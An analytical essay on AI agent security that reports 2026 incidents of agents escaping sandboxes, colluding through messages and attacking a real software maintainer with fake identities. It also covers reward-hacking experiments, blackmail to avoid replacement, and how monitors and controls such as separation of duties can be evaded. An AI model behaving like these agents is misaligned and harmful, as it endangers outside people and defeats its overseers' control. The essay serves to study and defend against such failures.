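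Recent models are closer to the stronger attacker. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra, a model then in development, might reach "Critical", the highest level on the company's scale of cyber capability. OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the isolated environments in which it trains new ones. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, the models escaped from hardened virtual machines, simulated computers that keep a program away from the real one. They also found new routes to the internet and communicated between tasks that OpenAI had isolated from each other. Specialists had built these barriers to resist attack, so the results are more worrying than flaws in ordinary business software would be.

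### The July 2026 incident and OpenAI's response

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating got past their isolation through infrastructure that their sandboxes shared, and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI described its revised safeguards in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, the company now trains its most advanced models without an internet connection, inside three barriers: a sandbox that limits what the model can do, a virtual machine, and a network boundary that cuts off the whole group of computers from the internet. Its strongest models continually look for ways through these barriers. Monitoring covers everything these models produce during research, and the software automatically stops a job if it detects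 that the model has reached the internet.

OpenAI also built a central system for stopping models after a second, smaller failure showed the need for one. On 20 September, a research model gained limited internet access during training. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch had failed. The new system, which OpenAI's *Control Room* describes, halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. It acts on the machinery that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher has not written a stop function. If the system goes down, the models stop too, which follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. The system still depends on monitoring to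 detect trouble, because the 35 seconds start only after a person or program decides to intervene.

The isolation applies mainly to research. Once a model passes a safety review, employees can use it in their work, and it gets access to the internet and to OpenAI's Slack messages and source code. 日本時事新聞 reports that the company calls this a major change in risk and from then on relies more on the model's training, classifiers that block dangerous requests, and monitoring. The strongest containment therefore covers the stage when the model least needs outside access, which fits the argument that useful work requires real access.

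### A badly drawn boundary or a stronger attacker

Defenders of the systems view attribute the failure to the isolation boundary. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that OpenAI's isolation did not properly control shared services and indirect routes, and therefore violated complete mediation, secure information flow and least privilege.

OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), gives this reading some support. It says that the company had not applied all the safeguards it uses for customers to these evaluations, and was not running the software that monitors a model's written reasoning on them either. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. One of its teams had noticed forbidden activity in late May, but the people who handled the first security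 alert in July did not know how significant it was.

The other reading is that ordinary boundaries no longer hold against such models. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, but the agents got past it by exploiting previously unknown flaws. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said that many other models, including freely downloadable ones, would soon have similar abilities. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI also concluded that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models.

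The first reading explains the July incident well. A stricter design would not have given the agents the shared route they used, and better monitoring would probably have caught them earlier. It also explains the September failure, which was caused by a gap in the network's configuration. But a company that follows sound practice still has to configure every service correctly and keep it free of exploitable flaws, and models can now search for mistakes far more persistently than most earlier attackers could. The escapes from hardened virtual machines are harder to blame on carelessness. They suggest that boundaries good enough against earlier attackers need much more work, but not that a correct boundary would fail.

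### Why copies of one model may fail together

Developers often add a second barrier in case the first fails. Suppose one agent proposes payments, another reviews them, and each goes wrong in 1 per cent of cases. If their failures are independent, both go wrong together in 0.01 per cent of cases. If the failures always coincide, it happens in 1 per cent, and the reviewer adds nothing. In general, if each agent fails with probability *q* and the correlation between their failures is *ρ*, the chance that both fail is

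*q*² + *ρq*(1 − *q*).

With *q* at 1 per cent and a correlation of 0.3, both fail in about 0.31 per cent of cases, so the reviewer reduces bad payments about threefold instead of a hundredfold.

Compartments that run copies of the same model can fail together, just as two ordinary processes can when they use the same faulty library. The copies share everything they learned in training, so a text that misleads one will probably mislead another, and a backdoor will work in every copy that encounters its trigger. Separate permissions still limit what each copy can do, but they don't make the copies' failures independent.

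In the July incident, agents in separate sandboxes, with similar training and similarly hopeless tasks, tended to go wrong in the same way. Of the tasks that the agents discussed in unauthorised messages, 93 per cent came from a group of 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, out of 898 in the evaluation. But OpenAI also found agents that read the messages, recognised that the others were attacking real systems, and refused to join in.

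Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* suggests that agents also spread the bad behaviour by influencing one another. It says the strength of this effect is unclear, because agents were unlikely to find other agents' messages unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. An experiment can separate influence from an existing tendency to cheat by controlling what each agent reads.

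### Vaid's experiments on cheating

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments of this kind, with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one wrong test, which correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy that test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report that the task was impossible. Each agent worked in a private copy of the task, but in most experiments it could read a record of its teammates' submissions. Vaid varied what the record contained.

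These results are for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used for about 80 per cent of the agents:

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only its own task | 7% |
| A record containing only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

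The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat. A check can therefore reject nearly every cheat and still fail to stop cheating if other agents can read the rejected submissions. Some agents also cheated without seeing an example. In teams whose record was still empty, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted.

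Vaid tested networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. On one problem, the overall share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds, but only to 12 per cent when honest agents posted warnings. On another problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task.

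The cheating spread through a record that the system allowed these agents to read. None of them broke through a barrier, so a monitor that controlled access would have had nothing to block. Compartments that share their work can evidently fail together even when the barriers between them hold.

The experiments also give some evidence that compartments help. In one, agents that had seen an accepted cheat were given a new problem and an empty record. They cheated again in 70 per cent of cases, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 per cent, so starting a new copy with little inherited text removed most of the effect.

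Vaid did not test whether teams of identical models are more vulnerable than mixed teams. The other OpenAI models and two small open models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Using different models in different compartments may help, but only if they respond differently to the same opportunity to cheat. Cheating on a broken test is a mild offence, and an agent that copies it might not copy another agent stealing a password.

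### Testing and proofs by AI

The same abilities can help the people who build enforcers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give defenders an advantage by finding and fixing weaknesses first. An enforcer's developers have its source code and can test it before any untrusted agent runs. Testing reduces the number of flaws but can't show that none remain. If the tester is a copy of the model that the enforcer has to contain, a misaligned copy might not report a flaw it finds.

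A machine-checked proof avoids both problems. A small program called a proof checker verifies every step, so nobody needs to trust the proof's author, which can be an AI model. The main obstacle has been that proofs like seL4's take months of skilled work. Models that write proofs could make it practical to verify small enforcers, such as a gate that checks an agent's tool calls, and to verify each new version. This would not work for an enforcer that is itself a language model, because a proof needs a precise specification of what the enforcer should allow and, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out, none exists for such an enforcer.

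If an untrusted model writes the proof that an enforcer is secure, people would also have to write the security statement and its definitions themselves, and keep both where the model cannot alter them. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that had to prove mathematical statements. One found a way to change what the symbols in a statement meant without changing its text, which made an unproven conjecture trivially true, and the checker accepted the result. The platform saved accepted proofs in a shared library, where other agents found them, and the group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

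Even a valid proof of the right statement depends on several assumptions. It usually assumes that the processor behaves as described, but attacks like Spectre exploited behaviour that such descriptions left out. The program that runs must also be the one the proof covers. This condition can fail, as in Jing's early gate, where an agent could replace a file after it was approved but before it ran. Finally, every route to a protected resource must go through the verified code.

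That last assumption is the most relevant to the July incident. A proof of the sandbox alone would not have covered the infrastructure that the sandboxes shared, and such general-purpose services are much larger than the seL4 kernel. OpenAI could remove many of them from its models' reach by taking training offline, but an agent that answers mail or works on a company's live systems needs such services.

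## What agents have done with access they were given

The agents in OpenAI's July incident first had to escape their isolation. Late that month, agents in a British government test attacked real people over an internet connection the testers had deliberately given them. Because no barrier failed, the British case is a better test of what agents do with legitimate access.

### The British test of July 2026

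The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models to find out what they could do in the wrong hands. In one test, it asked agents running on seven models to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
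|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The five other models had fewer than nine runs each on average, so their clean record does not show that they were much safer.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then wrongly concluded that a public software project was connected to its task. It tried to add harmful code to the project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it. An outside developer warned that the code was malicious, and the maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of harm from any of the 19 actions, but reported that in several cases only the vigilance of the people involved had prevented harm.

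No agent broke out of the sandbox. AISI reported in August that none had tried to break out or had attacked AISI's systems. Anthropic later examined eight other runs and found that Mythos 5 had repeatedly guessed at the evaluation computer's password in six of them, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

AISI attributes the behaviour to several causes. The agents were persistent, the task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions ruled out the intended solution. XenoSpectrum reports that seven of ten Mythos 5 runs with this mistake included attempts to attack the forbidden route. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where the intended solution was possible. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against dangerous requests, and it had not told the agents what they must not do on the internet, as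 the legal news service Out-Law also notes. Earlier models had not seemed to need to be told.

AISI also cautions that it observed few events, under unusual conditions, and cannot estimate how often agents would behave this way elsewhere. It could not tell when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

### Whether the agents needed the internet

On the systems view, all this happened because AISI gave its agents too much access. Willison was surprised that AISI had not restricted the agents' network access at all, and found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given that the safety filters were also off. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell similarly blames the human decisions behind the test: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks."

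AISI gave the agents access because they needed to download tools, and because a test of what an attacker could do with a model is more realistic if the model has what an attacker would have. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety company Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the experiment was "good science and reasonable practice", though it should have had dedicated monitoring from the start. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, also put the lack of dedicated monitoring first. The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour.

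The agents evidently needed less access than they had, so the July test violated least privilege. Downloading a tool does not require opening accounts, posting on a public site or writing to strangers. AISI already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations, and it concedes that it should have reconsidered the access sooner as models improved. It has since built finer controls for these evaluations too, and *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that it could resume most of its testing by 1 October. *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) reports a similar change at OpenAI, which has replaced the live internet in its training with a stored copy of the web that agents can read without being able to contact anyone.

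This remedy has limits. Many companies use agents to work on shared software, and these agents have to post proposed changes and discuss them with maintainers. A monitor that allowed this would also have allowed most of what Mythos 5 did to the software project, because each step was an ordinary request to a public website. A different kind of restriction stopped the harmful code. Anyone can propose a change to a public project, but only its maintainers can accept one. Mythos 5 could not accept its own change, so it tried to gain that authority through the maintainer.

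In four earlier incidents, a set-up mistake gave Claude models internet access during tests that were supposed to have none, and the models reached real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for further cases in about 481 million records of its models' activity. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. This suggests that serious cases are rare, although most of the records probably come from agents that had no internet access to misuse. The result also depends partly on Claude's judgement of Claude models, because Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million records that a first scan had flagged.

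### Evidence that the target was real

Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. If it had simply misunderstood, better information should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this at AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026).

An agent on a long task periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the harmful code and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue, using software that imitated the internet's responses. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked it directly whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the rules allowed it.

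With about four edits, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with 16 edits, it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples, though with so few samples the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent. Adding a plain prohibition therefore worked far better than evidence alone. If the agent had had no means of contacting the maintainer, the attack would have failed every time.

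Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would do real harm. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, also showed more signs of recognising that the situation might be a test of its alignment, which may partly explain its restraint. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped its newer models, while AISI cannot rule out that they were careful because they suspected a test. Which explanation is right matters to anyone who wants to give a newer model wider access because it did well in tests.

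### Anthropic's simulated company

The AISI agents had a hacking task. *Agentic Misalignment*, an experiment Anthropic published a year earlier, in June 2025, tested whether agents with ordinary office work would also misuse their access. Models worked as email agents at an invented company, with no injected instructions. They could read the company's mail and send messages of their own.

In the best-known scenario, which first appeared in Anthropic's safety report on Claude 4, the emails showed that the company was about to replace the model and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Willison notes that Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer cancelled the replacement. The 2025 study used a similar story about an executive, gave the model a business goal that conflicted with the company's new direction, and tested 16 models from several developers.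 When faced with both the conflict and the threat of replacement, leading models used blackmail in 65 to 96 per cent of trials, according to VentureBeat. In other scenarios, models leaked confidential designs or took actions that could have led to someone's death.

Access controls would have done little to stop the blackmail. The agent's job was to read the company's mail and write to its employees, and the threat was an email to one employee. A list of permitted recipients would have allowed it, as would a rule against sending company data to outsiders, so catching it would have required checking the email's content.

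The main objection is that the researchers had left the models few options besides blackmail. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic acknowledged this. Its scenarios made the models choose between failing at the goal and doing harm, while a real employee or agent could complain to a manager or accept the decision. The affair and the replacement also appeared close together in a small set of emails, so the model may have taken blackmail for the expected next step. The rates of 65 to 96 per cent are therefore almost no guide to how often an office agent would blackmail anyone.

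The researchers argued that similar results across developers suggested a risk common to such agents rather than a quirk of one company's training. That is fair, though all the models faced the same artificial choice. Still, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed more often when it wrote that the situation was real (55.1 per cent of trials) than when it wrote that it was being tested (6.5 per cent). One would expect the opposite if the model had only been playing along with an obvious story. But the researchers did not control what the model believed, so the two groups of trials may have differed in other ways.

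Later experiments used less contrived tasks. The security company Irregular gave agents ordinary assignments that included common phrases, such as a note that the task was urgent. After getting "access denied" errors, some of the agents attacked the system that had refused them, without being told to. Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated security exercises in which a model could attack people unconnected with the exercise, and found that other models besides Mythos 5 did so. Neither set of results shows how often this happens in normal use. Together with the July incident, they show that an agent can turn to harmful methods when there is no attacker, no threat to its existence and no aim beyond finishing its task.

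### Permissions as a cap, and other safeguards for the rest

Many practitioners take a position between the two views. They want permissions to limit the worst that an agent can do, and other safeguards to reduce the harm it can do within those permissions.

*An Introduction to Google's Approach to AI Agent Security* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) recommends that every agent have a human responsible for it, limited powers, and actions that people can observe. Fixed rules outside the model form the first layer of defence. They are predictable but take little account of context, so they block some harmless actions and allow some harmful ones. A second layer uses trained models to recognise attacks and risky plans. These models can take context into account but cannot guarantee anything, so Google wants both layers.

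In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Nadella (2026), who runs Microsoft, reaches much the same position by comparing models to employees. He proposes to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". He argues that a model may be mistaken or compromised without being malicious, so the controls on its access should sit outside it, and companies should assume from the start that it is compromised. He also says that every important action should leave a record the model cannot alter, that no model should check its own work, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task.

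Most of these controls are standard practice for human insiders. In *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, Neely (2026) notes that a bank does not let an analyst sign payments from its treasury account just because the analyst is brilliant. The bank keeps an audited register of who may sign for what. Neely observes that most companies have no such register for their agents. American bank regulators also advise that staff in sensitive posts take two consecutive weeks of leave each year, so that somebody else handles their accounts and may notice a fraud that needs daily upkeep. A company could do the same with an agent by giving its work to a different model for two weeks.

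In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI (2026) similarly concludes that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected, and that people still need to understand why models exceed their limits. The National Cyber Security Centre's advice to design systems as if an attacker controls the model fits this approach. Researchers in the field of AI control also design safeguards on the assumption that the model may work against them.

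The combined view is only as good as the safeguards it adds. Four of them are older than AI: separation of duties, limits on amount and rate, reversible actions, and human approval.

### Separation of duties

Clark, a computer scientist, and Wilson, who worked for an accounting firm, brought the first of these into computer security in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They argued that military systems were mainly designed to keep secrets, while businesses cared more about preventing fraud and error. Businesses had long used two methods to do this.

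One is the well-formed transaction. Employees may not change data however they like, but only through procedures that keep the records consistent. Bookkeepers, for example, used to write in ink and correct a mistake with a further entry, which left the original visible. The other is separation of duties, which divides a transaction into parts that different people must carry out. Clark and Wilson's example is a purchase:

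1. Someone authorises the order.
2. Someone records that the goods have arrived.
3. Someone records that the invoice has arrived.
4. Someone authorises the payment, which requires the other three records to agree.

An employee who controls all four steps can order goods from an invented company and pay for them. If four people each control one step, a false record will disagree with the others unless some of the four conspire. Least privilege alone does not ensure this division, because it would let one person hold all four permissions if the job included every step, whereas separation of duties requires the company to change the job.

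The rule carries over well to software that agents use. Examples are the maintainer's right to refuse Mythos 5's code and Jing's gate, which approves an agent's actions but cannot propose any. The rule carries over less well to a group of agents, because Clark and Wilson relied on conspiracies being difficult. In the AISI test, where nobody had told the agents to cooperate, one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind. Using different models to do the work and check it, as Nadella advises, should make such cooperation harder, but a person or ordinary software is safer for at least one of the steps.

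### The invoice example with more safeguards

In the earlier invoice example, an agent could steal either with one day of false invoices or by adding 100 euros to each of 20 genuine invoices a day for 200 days. Suppose the company now adds the four safeguards one after another:

- *A limit on the daily total.* The genuine invoices average 2,500 euros, or 50,000 euros a day, so the company sets the limit at 60,000.
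- *A delay.* Payments wait for two days before the money leaves, and staff can cancel them in that time.
- *Separation of duties.* For 18 of the 20 invoices, other people enter the order and confirm the delivery, and software refuses to pay more than the order. The other two, such as repair bills, have no price agreed in advance.
- *Human checks.* A person picks one in 20 of the unmatched invoices at random and confirms the amount with the supplier, which takes one call every ten days.

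The table assumes that the agent keeps to its original two methods. Each row includes the safeguards above it.

| Safeguards | Loss from false invoices | Loss from small overpayments |
|---|---|---|
| Original limits | 100,000 euros | 400,000 euros |
| Limit on the daily total | 60,000 euros | 400,000 euros |
| Two-day delay | 0 | 396,000 euros |
| Orders that other people enter | 0 | 39,600 euros |
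| Random checks with suppliers | 0 | About 1,600 euros on average |

The daily limit and the delay work against the crude theft, because someone notices it after a day, while the money is still there. They do little against the quiet theft, because nobody notices it until day 200, when all but the last two days' payments have gone. Matching invoices to orders limits the agent to overpaying two invoices a day, by a total of 200 euros. With the random checks, the agent overpays 20 invoices on average before someone checks one. About four of those payments are still waiting, so the company loses 100 euros on each of the other 16, or about 1,600 euros.

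A compromised agent that knew the rules would switch to overpaying the two unmatched invoices by as much as possible, because the chance of a check does not depend on the amount. It could raise each from 2,500 euros to the limit of 5,000, and the average loss would then be about 41,000 euros. If the company sent any unmatched invoice above 3,000 euros to a person, the agent could steal at most 500 euros per invoice, and the average loss would fall to about 8,000 euros. A tighter payment limit did little in the original example, but it matters much more once checks have shortened the time the agent has to steal.

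These figures hold only if the agent cannot write the orders, predict which invoices the person will check, or answer the supplier's phone. The person must also recognise overpayments. If the person misses half of them, the average loss from small overpayments rises from about 1,600 to about 3,600 euros. This is a realistic concern, given how much overreach the participants in Yan's study approved. Random checks are easier for people than constant approval, because a person who makes one call every ten days has time to make it carefully.

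The arrangement also means that people have to enter the orders and handle the larger repair bills, and that some suppliers have to wait for their money. The agent still does most of the work the company wanted it to do.

### Harm that nobody can undo

These safeguards work unusually well for money because a limit can cap the loss, and a company can often absorb a small loss. They work less well for information. The email assistant could give away the password-reset email in a single message, so a limit of 20 emails a day would not help, and nobody can take the message back once the stranger has read it. A delay would help only if someone noticed the message before it was sent, and a user who had to review every waiting email would gain little from having the assistant.

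Permissions have to be the main safeguard against this kind of harm. The company can let the assistant write drafts freely but keep security codes out of the mail it can read, since no routine reply needs them. Similarly, an agent can edit files freely if the system keeps earlier versions that the agent has no permission to delete.

Monitoring is the usual answer where neither permissions nor delays are enough, and some monitors read the model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Mythos 5's reasoning would have been hard to judge this way because it often dismissed possible harm on poor grounds. For example, it concluded that the project's maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its after-the-fact monitor would probably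 not have flagged the same model in an earlier incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable. In many of the simulated attacks, models did not mention possible harm at all, which gives such a monitor even less evidence.

The AISI incident ended when security software flagged data leaving through a network the test did not need. The alert did not depend on the model's reasoning, but it worked only because the traffic was unusual. An email assistant sends mail all day, so a monitor that counts messages or checks their destinations would not flag one more reply to someone who had just emailed.
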